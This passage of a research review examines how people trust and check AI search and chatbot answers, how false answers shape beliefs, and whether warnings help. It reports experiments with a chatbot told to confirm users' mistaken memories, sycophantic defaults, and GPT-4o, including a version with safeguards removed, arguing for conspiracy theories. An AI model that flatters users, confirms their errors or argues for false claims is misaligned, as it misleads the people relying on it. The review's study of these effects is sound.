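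| Version | Change in trust, compared with the plain AI answer | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| With links to sources | +0.09 | 3% |
| With coloured marks showing how well the web supports a claim | −0.16 | Under 1% |
| With an explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 | 77% |
| With the share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 | 64% |
| Presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 | 27% |

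The researchers calculated these probabilities by reshuffling people among the groups 500 times and recalculating the differences each time. The paper's abstract reports that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but that difference fails this check. The check does support the finding that people were somewhat less willing to share an answer with a friend when they thought AI had written it.

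Links increased trust by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and people trusted answers about as much when one link was faulty. For seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral made a second version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could be due to chance, though the true fall could be as large as 0.05, about half of what links had added. The other links in each answer still worked, so the experiment did not test answers whose sources were all bad. People did not become more suspicious when the first answer they saw contained a bad link, although they spent the most time on that answer.

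The coloured marks had a larger effect. Orange meant that Google had found content that disagreed with a statement or had found nothing relevant, and green meant that it had found similar content. People saw either both colours or only orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, the averages suggest that orange alone lowered trust by roughly a third of a point and that the two colours together hardly changed it. Li and Aral conclude more broadly that the marks lowered trust whether they signalled high or low confidence, but no group saw only green, so the experiment cannot show what a mark of high confidence does by itself.

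Lower trust was also a reasonable reaction to the orange marks, because the researchers had placed them by hand on claims for which they found conflicting evidence online. The experiment measured how much trust changed, but did not test whether the marks helped people tell true claims from false ones.

These policy questions are closer to civic life than most of the material in the other experiments, as the table shows.

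| Experiment | Subjects | Civic or historical content |
|---|---|---|
| Anderl and colleagues | General knowledge and health | The Titanic's death toll, facts about Slovenia |
| Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero | Health | None |
| Huschens and colleagues | General reference texts | One text on the US Senate |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Exam questions and trivia | History and politics, among other subjects |
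| Li and Aral | Policy debates and public problems | Most questions |

None of the five experiments focused on voting deadlines, benefit rules or court rulings. People already have opinions on gun control and may call an answer biased when they disagree with it. They have no such reason to reject a false deadline, so they may accept one more easily than the experiments suggest.

### How often people open the sources

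Pew's 2025 study of web browsing tracked the Google searches of 900 US adults during March of that year, rather than asking them what they did. When a results page had an AI summary, people clicked on a link inside the summary in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one.

The summaries don't explain the whole drop from 15% to 8%. Google shows them more often for some kinds of search, and a question that a short paragraph can answer may need fewer clicks anyway. Someone who doesn't click may also know the answer already or check it later in another way. But the 1% figure shows that people rarely use a summary's own links to check it. The study covered Google's summaries, and the rate could well be different for chatbots, which people open on purpose.

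People report checking far more often than this. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 poll, about a third of those who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked through to the sources. If that third opened a link in only half of their visits, the overall rate would be about 17%. Some respondents may have counted clicks on the ordinary results further down the page, and the two studies covered different countries. Even so, the gap is too wide for self-reports to be a good measure of checking.

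Participants in the experiments also did little checking. Li and Aral counted clicks on each page, but most of these were participants entering their ratings. Adding links raised the count by a third of a click per answer and the time spent by about six seconds. Even if every extra click opened a source, people opened only about one source for every three answers, and the extra attention faded after the first few answers. Of the 600 people recruited for Anderl and colleagues' first experiment, 44 said they had looked up any of the facts online. Paid participants have little reason to check whether a fact about hookah smoking is true, so people deciding how to vote may check more.

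Li and Aral also report that people who trusted an answer more spent slightly less time on it. Each extra point of trust went with about one second less on a page that typically took around 50 seconds. Trust explained only about a thousandth of the variation in time, so a person's trust rating is almost useless for predicting how carefully they will read.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked people in German-speaking countries how they check ChatGPT's answers. Of the chatbot users in their survey, 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. The paper also cites a figure from KPMG and the University of Melbourne that 66% of employees rely on AI output without checking its accuracy. That is close to the 62% in the survey who check selectively or never, and so leave at least some answers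 unchecked.

Even the 38% figure is probably too high. Ryser and colleagues noticed that some participants who said they always verified answers also admitted accepting the chatbot's summaries uncritically. One person who did not check answers explained, "I trust that the information was taken from valid Google sources".

### Trust after a false answer

People do not necessarily stop trusting chatbots after encountering a hallucination. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% of users said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot.

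These answers are hard to interpret. Only 68% of users said they had come across a hallucination, so some of those who reported no change may have had nothing to react to. Others had been sceptical from the start and had little trust to lose. The survey itself also caused some of the reported loss of trust by showing participants an example of a hallucination. After seeing it, one wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". The 192 participants came mostly through a university's channels, LinkedIn and email. They answered only once, in December 2024 or early January 2025, so the survey records how they remembered their trust changing and doesn't compare measurements from before and after.

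In written comments, many participants said their trust depended on how much a mistake would matter. One trusted ChatGPT completely when a mistake would not matter, and about 70–80% when the information had to be correct. Another was more likely to check an answer if it seemed illogical, if they knew too little to judge it themselves, or if an error would have serious consequences.

Checking selectively is sensible, but it depends on recognizing which questions are risky. Several participants said they did not bother to check simple facts or general knowledge. A registration deadline and the age limit for a childcare subsidy both look like simple facts, so people who check only when a question seems difficult could easily accept a wrong answer about either.

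### Who relies most on the answers

Age predicts use better than it predicts trust. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of US adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. Yet adults under 30 were more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society and themselves. Li and Aral found no clear age pattern in how links or marks of doubt affected trust, though younger people tended to react more strongly when other users had found an answer unhelpful. Younger adults probably see more false answers because they ask more questions, but there is little evidence that they are more likely to believe a given answer.

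In Li and Aral's experiment, people with a college degree trusted AI answers more than people without one, but adding links to sources raised trust more among people without a degree. Similarly, Republicans trusted AI answers more than Democrats did, but links had a larger effect on Democrats.

In the American experiment, frequent AI users gave AI answers higher trust ratings, perhaps because people who trust chatbots use them more. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, however, found no relationship between how often people used language models and how credible they found the ChatGPT texts, whether true or false. Only 146 people saw the ChatGPT format, so the study could have missed a modest relationship in either direction. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that using chatbots teaches people to recognize false answers.

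Knowledge of the subject should help more. If a chatbot says that a criminal conviction always bars people from voting, an election clerk would spot the error at once, but a person with a conviction who has never voted can judge the answer only by its wording unless they open the link. Familiarity is not the same as knowledge, though. In the Polish study, people gave slightly higher ratings to claims they had heard before, including the false ones, so someone who has often heard this claim about convictions may find the chatbot's answer more convincing.

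## What a wrong answer does to a reader's beliefs

A reader who finds a chatbot's answer credible may still soon forget it, or check it before acting on it. To learn whether false answers change beliefs, researchers have to question people before and after they read one, or compare them with people who read something else. Several teams have done this with headlines, crimes, conspiracy theories and policy debates, but not with voting deadlines or benefit rules.

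### Wrong verdicts on true headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 US adults 40 political headlines, half of them true. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it. Each half was divided into four groups. The first saw only the headlines, the second also saw fact checks by people, and the third also saw fact checks by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The fourth could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact checks.

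ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave no clear verdict on the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, labeling three true and four false and giving no clear verdict on 13.

Discernment is the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. The human fact checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact checks lowered it by 4.5 points among people who had to see them, which could be due to chance. The effect was clearer for six headlines, which account for about three-quarters of that drop. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT called false was about 13 points lower than among people who saw no fact check, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about was 9 points higher.

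ChatGPT correctly identified 18 headlines as false, but this did little to help participants. Human fact checks hardly changed belief in the false headlines either, and helped mostly by confirming true ones. Participants may already have doubted most of the false headlines, in which case ChatGPT was accurate mainly on the headlines where they needed the least help.

DeVerna and colleagues did not originally plan to break down the results by verdict, and four headlines are a small sample. They also found that people who chose to see ChatGPT's verdict were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones it had correctly called false. These people may have chosen to see verdicts on headlines they already found plausible, so this finding doesn't show that the verdicts misled them.

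### False memories

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot can distort what people remember seeing. The 200 participants watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three of the four groups then answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

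One group answered on a written form and another answered a chatbot with a fixed script. A third talked to a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to agree with every answer and elaborate on it. If someone accepted that there was a car, this chatbot praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably filmed it. The control group skipped this stage. Everyone then answered questions about the video, immediately and again a week later.

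| Group | False details remembered at once | False details remembered a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that confirmed wrong answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are average shares of the five false details. Chan and colleagues also describe 36.4% as the share of users who were misled, which is a different quantity. The false memories did last, as the researchers emphasize. But the control group's false memories nearly doubled over the week, so the gap between that group and the agreeable chatbot's users shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16.

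Few people will meet a chatbot instructed to confirm their mistakes, but ordinary sycophancy can also reinforce them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to finding the rule.

A later experiment is closer to looking something up. For *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an AI summary of the article, others discussed it with a chatbot, and a control group did neither. The summary or chatbot was either honest or mixed false points with true ones. People who talked to the misleading chatbot remembered the most false points and the fewest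 true ones.

The effect of the misleading summary is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, it increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026) explains in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the increase could have been due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

In both experiments, people had already seen the correct information. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar law has no memory of the right answer to compare with the reply, so these results may understate how easily people come to believe a false answer.

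### Chatbots that argue for a false claim

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person discussed the theory with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. In the first experiment, the average starting rating was about 55. The four experiments had 3,996 participants in total, and the table covers the first three.

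| Participants | Chatbot | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,092 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 814 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 818 | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot moved people about as far towards a theory as away from it, even though about nine in ten of the theories were false. But arguments against a theory more often produced large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour.

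People also rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and its information as newer to them. In the first experiment, their trust in AI rose slightly more after using it. A reader who has just accepted a false claim may therefore be more willing to ask the chatbot again.

The false beliefs were easy to undo. In the first experiment, the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. But this correction came immediately and addressed the specific claims the chatbot had made. Someone who gets a wrong answer at home can't expect that. Newer models may also be harder to misuse, since GPT-5.2 almost always refused to argue for the theories.

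In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion on a much larger scale. They assigned 76,977 UK adults to conversations about 707 political issues, using 19 models in total. They measured opinions on a 100-point scale against a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

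The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% of them accurate. The most persuasive versions were less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

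Persuasion and inaccuracy probably rise together because making many claims persuades people and a model pushed to make more of them gets more wrong, not because false claims persuade better than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it did not become more persuasive. The number of false claims also did not predict persuasion once they took the total number of claims into account. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of claims also predicts how persuasive human debaters are.

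These effects are probably larger than those of an ordinary wrong answer, such as one about court fees, which is not meant to persuade anyone.

### Accurate history that shifts opinions

An accurate answer can still influence readers. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. The summaries came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o, and the GPT-4o summaries were factually accurate. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

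Readers of GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57 and Wikipedia readers 3.47, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. Summaries that the researchers deliberately gave a liberal slant raised the average to 3.67, and those given a conservative slant lowered it to 3.36.

Shu and colleagues describe the default result as a shift from a moderate stance to a somewhat liberal one, which overstates a difference of a tenth of a point. The difference was also not clear among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Wikipedia may have a slant of its own, so the experiment shows that the two sources differ but not which is closer to neutral. Karell says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects are modest but could compound in people who use chatbots often. That is possible, but the experiment covered a single sitting and so did not test it.

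*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested what readers learned from such summaries, apparently in the same experiment. People who read the AI text scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on factual questions than people who read Wikipedia, so the average reader of the AI text did better than about two-thirds of the Wikipedia readers. A smaller experiment, in which 193 people read either an AI summary or a blog post by experts, found the same difference.

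The researchers made sure every text contained the answers, so they tested how well people remember AI text that is correct. A clearly written summary would presumably make a wrong date just as memorable.

### Chatbots compared with web search

Outside an experiment, the alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute. In the first trial, 1,147 UK residents rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. They then researched two of the four subjects, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots, and rated the statements again.

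Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones. Their research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 units on the statistical model's scale. This effect differed by 0.02 units between chatbot and search users, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, about two minutes less than search users.

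The trial found no sign of a difference between chatbots and search, but chatbots could still have been anywhere from about a third less effective to about 50% more effective. Luettgau and colleagues treat this result as evidence that the two methods are practically equal, because the interval contains the whole range they had defined as negligible, from −0.05 to 0.05. The usual test of equality requires the reverse, that the interval fit inside the negligible range.

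In a second trial with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support the user's existing views or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction changed what people learned, compared with standard GPT-4o. This seems to conflict with the large effects that Costello and Hackenburg found. The results may differ because people in this trial were trying to find out about a subject, while in the other two studies the whole conversation was an argument over one claim or policy.

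Two American experiments support the main result. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey assigned people to research crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with Google or with no help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help, but not substantially more than Google users.

A larger set of experiments is less favourable to chatbots. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments with more than 10,000 people, who learned about subjects such as gardening and scams. Those who used chatbots gained shallower knowledge and could give fewer concrete facts than those who used web search. Knowing less about a subject is a real drawback, but it is different from believing something false about it.

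AI-written text can also protect readers from rumours. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave 5,432 registered voters an AI-written article or a chatbot conversation just before the 2024 US election. Half received an explanation of why certain rumours, such as claims about noncitizen voting, were false, and the rest received material on a neutral topic. Everyone then read two published articles that made the false claims.

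On an 11-point scale, people who had received the warning material agreed with the rumours 0.32 points less than the others did. About a week later the difference was 0.20 points. Those who had received the material were also less inclined to believe election rumours it had not mentioned. These effects are small. The experiment shows that accurate AI text can help, but because the researchers had supplied the facts, it does not show how often a chatbot's own answers are accurate.

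### How knowledge can rise while some readers are misled

These results are compatible because an average can improve while some people end up worse off. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a rule, and 500 of them already know the right answer. The chatbot answers 900 people correctly and 100 incorrectly, regardless of what they knew, and 60% of people believe the answer they get.

Of the 900 who get a correct answer, 450 were not right before, and 270 of those now learn the rule. Of the 100 who get a wrong answer, 50 were right before, and 30 of those now believe something false. The number of people who are right rises from 500 to 740, so an experiment that reports only averages would show a gain of 24 percentage points but not the 30 people who lost a correct belief.

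In general, if *r* is the chatbot's accuracy, *p* is the share of people who were already right and *k* is the share who adopt the answer, then:

change in the share who are right = *k* × (*r* − *p*)

Average knowledge therefore rises whenever the chatbot is right more often than its users were. Even a mediocre chatbot can raise it on an obscure subject, where few people know the answer, but a fairly good one can lower it on a subject people already know well. If 95% of people knew the rule beforehand, the same 90% accurate chatbot would lower the share who are right by 3 points. GPT-3.5 confirmed only 3 of 20 true headlines, so unsurprisingly its fact checks did not help.

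The formula counts both people who don't know the rule and people who are wrong about it as not right, but the two groups may behave very differently. A voter who knows that she doesn't know the deadline may call the county, but one who has just read a false deadline has no reason to. In the example, another 30 people who were not right before adopt the wrong answer. Any of them who had been unsure are now worse off, although their switch does not change the average.

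The formula also assumes that people adopt right and wrong answers equally often. Readers are slightly better than chance at telling them apart, so the real balance should be a little more favourable.

### An estimate of lost votes

The number of people harmed depends on how many questions people ask, how many answers are wrong, how many readers believe the wrong answers and how many of those readers act on them. For the 2026 US election, Pew's survey and the audits provide starting points for the first two. About eight million adults were asking chatbots how, where or whether they could vote, and in one audit 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter. The other inputs are assumptions, and so are the low and high values.

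If these people asked two questions each, 60% of those who got a misleading answer believed it and 2% of the believers lost their vote by acting on it, then:

16 million × 5.9% × 60% × 2% ≈ 11,300 lost votes

The last column of the table shows how this result changes when one input moves from its low to its high value and the others stay the same.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Lost votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
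| Questions asked | 8 million | 16 million | 40 million | 5,700 to 28,000 |
| Share of answers that could mislead | 3% | 5.9% | 12% | 5,800 to 23,000 |
| Share of misled readers who believe the answer | 30% | 60% | 90% | 5,700 to 17,000 |
| Share of believers who lose their vote by acting on it | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 570 to 57,000 |

The total ranges from about 70 votes, with every input at its low value, to about 430,000, with every input at its high value, so the middle figure is only an illustration.

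The last input, the share of people who act on the false answer and lose a vote, is by far the least known. Surveys and audits put limits on the first two inputs, and experiments give some idea of the third. A wrong verdict changed about 13 in 100 answers about true headlines, though people probably accept a false deadline more easily. There is no comparable evidence for the last input, and Luettgau and colleagues write that field data linking chatbot use to later attitudes and behaviour "remain extremely sparse".

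The estimate also leaves out what people would have read without chatbots. If an ordinary web search would have misled them 4% of the time, chatbots would be responsible for only the extra 1.9 percentage points, or about 3,600 lost votes. If the search rate were 8%, chatbots would have saved about 4,000 votes. The evidence on this comparison is mixed. Five volunteers with a search engine did better than the best model on questions about official information, but in NPR's test of foreign propaganda, search engines failed more often than chatbots did.

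People also ask AI about civic matters other than voting. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that they ask about state services, taxes and courts, mostly for practical help. These questions come up all year, and a wrong answer about a benefit can cost someone money every week. Nobody has the figures to repeat the calculation for these questions.

### Distrust of agencies and archives

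A false answer can also damage trust in an institution that did nothing wrong. For example, an archive can seem to be hiding a document that a chatbot invented. Similarly, readers could lose trust in an election office because of a false claim that it discarded valid ballots.

There is very little direct evidence on how a false chatbot answer affects a reader's trust in institutions. Luettgau's trials measured trust in institutions, experts, the media and technology, and found that it changed in much the same way whether people used a chatbot or a search engine. But those people were researching general policy subjects, and the trials did not test what happens after a chatbot falsely accuses a particular agency.

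The election-rumour experiment offers an indirect comparison, since its false claims came from published articles and not from a chatbot. Voters who got the neutral material agreed with the rumours more after reading the two false articles, by about 0.19 points on the 11-point scale. Some of that rise could have another cause, because every participant read the articles.

The same experiment shows how hard it is to detect lasting effects on trust. The warning material initially raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.16 points, but about a week later Linegar and colleagues could no longer find a clear effect. By then the Republican candidate had won the election, which raised Republicans' confidence by about one point relative to Democrats'. The effect of a few false chatbot answers would be very difficult to detect alongside a change that large.

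There is no evidence, even indirect, about archives. A person whose request fails might blame the archive, the chatbot or both, and no experiment has measured which. An archive could easily find out. When its staff cannot find a document, they could ask the person who requested it where the reference came from and whether they believe the document exists.

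## Whether warnings and signs of doubt help

Most chatbots show a line near the text box saying that they can make mistakes. This general warning accompanies every answer, right or wrong. A targeted cue, such as "I'm not sure, but" before a date or a red mark on a doubtful number, appears only on answers or phrases that are likely to be wrong. Companies use both to make readers doubt false answers, but a warning can also make readers doubt true ones, and most answers are true.

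### The break-even condition

Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of questions correctly, and readers accept 90% of its true answers and 70% of its false ones. Readers judge correctly when they accept a true answer or reject a false one, so 78% of their judgements are correct (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%).

A general warning that lowers acceptance of both true and false answers by ten points reduces the share of answers readers judge correctly to 72% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40%). Readers catch more errors, but they also reject many more true answers. A targeted cue that lowers acceptance of false answers to 40%, without affecting acceptance of true ones, raises the share to 84% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%).

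In general, if *p* is the share of answers that are right, a warning raises the share of correct judgements only when:

(1 − *p*) × drop in belief in false answers > *p* × drop in belief in true answers

If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, a general warning helps readers overall only if it lowers belief in false answers more than four times as much as belief in true ones. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, it must lower belief in false answers more than nineteen times as much. A warning that helped readers of a poor chatbot can therefore harm readers of a better one.

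The condition treats both mistakes as equally bad, but accepting a false answer often does more harm than rejecting a true one. A voter who doubts a correct registration deadline may spend a minute checking the county's website, while one who accepts a wrong deadline may lose the chance to vote. If accepting a false answer does ten times as much harm, even the ten-point drop in both is worthwhile. This assumes that people who doubt an answer check it, since someone who gives up on voting instead is no better off.

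### General warnings

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a general warning on 419 Americans. They had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions: an accurate one, one with subtle inventions and one with obvious inventions. For a question about the sun's colour seen from space, the accurate answer was white, the subtly false one was pale violet and the obviously false one was neon green.

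Each participant rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half saw every answer with a notice that it might contain inaccurate information.

| Answer | Average rating without the warning | Average rating with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle inventions | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obvious inventions | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in the false answers without visibly lowering belief in the accurate ones. Based on these averages, the warning would help no matter how accurate the chatbot was. But the published statistics are also compatible with a drop of up to about 0.08 points in the rating of accurate answers. If 80% of a chatbot's answers were accurate, a drop that large would outweigh the benefit.

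Even with the warning, participants recognized only 32% of the subtle inventions, compared with 25% without it. For obvious inventions, the figures were 57% and 48%. The warning had no clear effect on how willing people were to share false answers. Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were false, far more than a current chatbot would give. Nahar and colleagues also left out politics and other polarizing subjects.

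*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a general warning with two other methods. The 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was right about half the time. One group saw only the advice, and another also saw a reminder to verify the information. For a third group, highlighting marked the words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth group saw an argument for an answer, but the argument never stated the answer.

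The table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The last column applies the break-even condition to the other two.

| Version | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Raises correct decisions if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | (baseline) |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | Always |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | Advice is right less than 56% of the time |
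| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | Advice is right less than 70% of the time |

The reminder's apparent advantage could easily be due to chance. Bo and colleagues report that it was the only method that clearly improved the ratio of good switches to bad ones, but that was one clear improvement in twelve tests of the ratio, across the logic questions and a second task in which people guessed the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. The groups also did not clearly differ in how many logic questions they finally got right.

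Bo and colleagues deliberately excluded factual questions, because people either know the answer or don't. Questions about voting deadlines are of this kind. People can discover by reasoning that advice about a logic puzzle is wrong, but they can't work out when Ohio closes voter registration that way.

General warnings seem to have a larger effect on persuasion. In two experiments with 3,208 people in total, a general warning reduced the change in people's attitudes and beliefs by 45.9% (*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 2026). But resisting an argument is different from recognizing a false statement. In Hackenburg's British experiments on persuasion, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, so a reader who discounted everything the models argued would have dismissed about four true claims for every false one.

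Evidence from medical students is less encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on how people react to AI errors, lists a trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which students made diagnoses with ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes. According to the title of the trial's report, such warnings "fail".

### Whether readers stop noticing

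A notice that AI can make mistakes repeats what most people already know and doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of these, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. In a survey of German speakers by Ryser and colleagues, 82% of chatbot users already knew about hallucinations.

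Kelley and colleagues also asked people to highlight the words they liked or disliked in sample notices. For the phrase "AI can make mistakes", likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.5 to 1. For "Verify the results", the ratio was 4 to 1. Some respondents wanted more practical help, and one wrote, "I would like to know how they want us to double check."

Based on these reactions, Kelley and colleagues advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings, explain clearly how to check answers, and describe how their models are improving. The advice on checking is sensible, but the other two recommendations rest on what people like to read, which may have little to do with what makes them careful. Telling readers that a model is constantly improving could make them less careful. Most of the researchers work for Google, which has to decide what warnings to put on its own chatbot, and the others work for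 the Ad Council, an advertising non-profit.

People may also stop noticing a warning that never changes. Someone who asks a chatbot five questions a day sees it about 1,800 times a year. Bo and colleagues compare this possible effect to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore an alarm that keeps going off for no reason. They suggest that a fixed warning may work best for new or occasional users. Their experiment was too short to test this, since people typically finished it in under ten minutes. Nahar's experiment, which took about sixteen minutes, was also too short.

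*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) provides only very weak evidence that people ignore warning banners. In the study, 52 people read short passages about finance, health and AI, with warnings in various positions or none at all, and rated how much the warning had influenced them. For the passages about AI, the average rating was 3.11 out of 5 with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no warning. People who saw no warning cannot have been influenced by one, so their nearly identical rating mostly shows that the question did not work. Todkar did not measure how reactions changed with repeated exposure.

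A chatbot company could find out fairly easily whether readers get used to the notice. It could hide the notice from a random half of its new users for six months and compare how often the two groups open a source or question an answer each month. If the difference shrinks over time, readers are getting used to the notice.

### Doubt in the chatbot's own words

In September 2023, researchers tested what happens when a chatbot says it is unsure. They gave Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, along with answers from a fictional search engine that was wrong half the time. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but". Participants could look things up elsewhere.

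People who saw only confident answers got 64% of the questions right, while those who saw doubt expressed in the first person got 73% right. Impersonal expressions of doubt raised the figure from 64% to 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had no AI did as well as any of these groups, with 74% right, because half of the engine's answers were wrong.

Within the first-person group, doubt raised participants' accuracy from 44% to 52% on questions the engine got wrong, but lowered it from 92% to 89% on questions the engine got right. By the break-even condition, this kind of doubt helps if the chatbot is right less than about 74% of the time, compared with about 57% for the impersonal version. Both estimates are rough because the breakdown was exploratory and the differences within each group were uncertain.

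These limits look low for a modern chatbot, but the researchers added the doubt at random, so it appeared as often on right answers as on wrong ones. A chatbot that expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong would do better. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid such language, because people who saw first-person doubt were less willing to use the search engine in future, although its answers were otherwise the same.

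The exact words matter too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer when it opened with different phrases:

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

The individual figures are imprecise, since all of them are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be due to chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is too large for that. A developer who wants a chatbot to express moderate doubt may find that "I'm not sure" puts nearly everyone off an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

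### Explanations, links and contradictions

Some features of an answer affect belief though they aren't meant as warnings. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested 308 US adults, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

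The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows how many questions people would get right if Theta were correct 80% of the time and they reacted in the same way.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers correct, if Theta were right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 58% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 66% |
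| Links | 73% | 68% | 65% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 69% |

People agreed more often with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

Explanations increased overreliance, as Kim and colleagues emphasize, but they increased agreement with right answers even more. With an 80% accurate chatbot, readers would get more questions right with explanations than without them, despite accepting more false answers. Whether explanations help overall depends on how much harm the extra false answers do.

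Links had a better effect, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. This fits Li and Aral's finding that links slightly increase trust, because readers can generally trust linked answers more and still reject one that its linked page contradicts. Several of Kim's participants treated missing links as a warning sign. They would have been right about voting questions, since only about a third of the unlinked answers in ISD's audit were complete.

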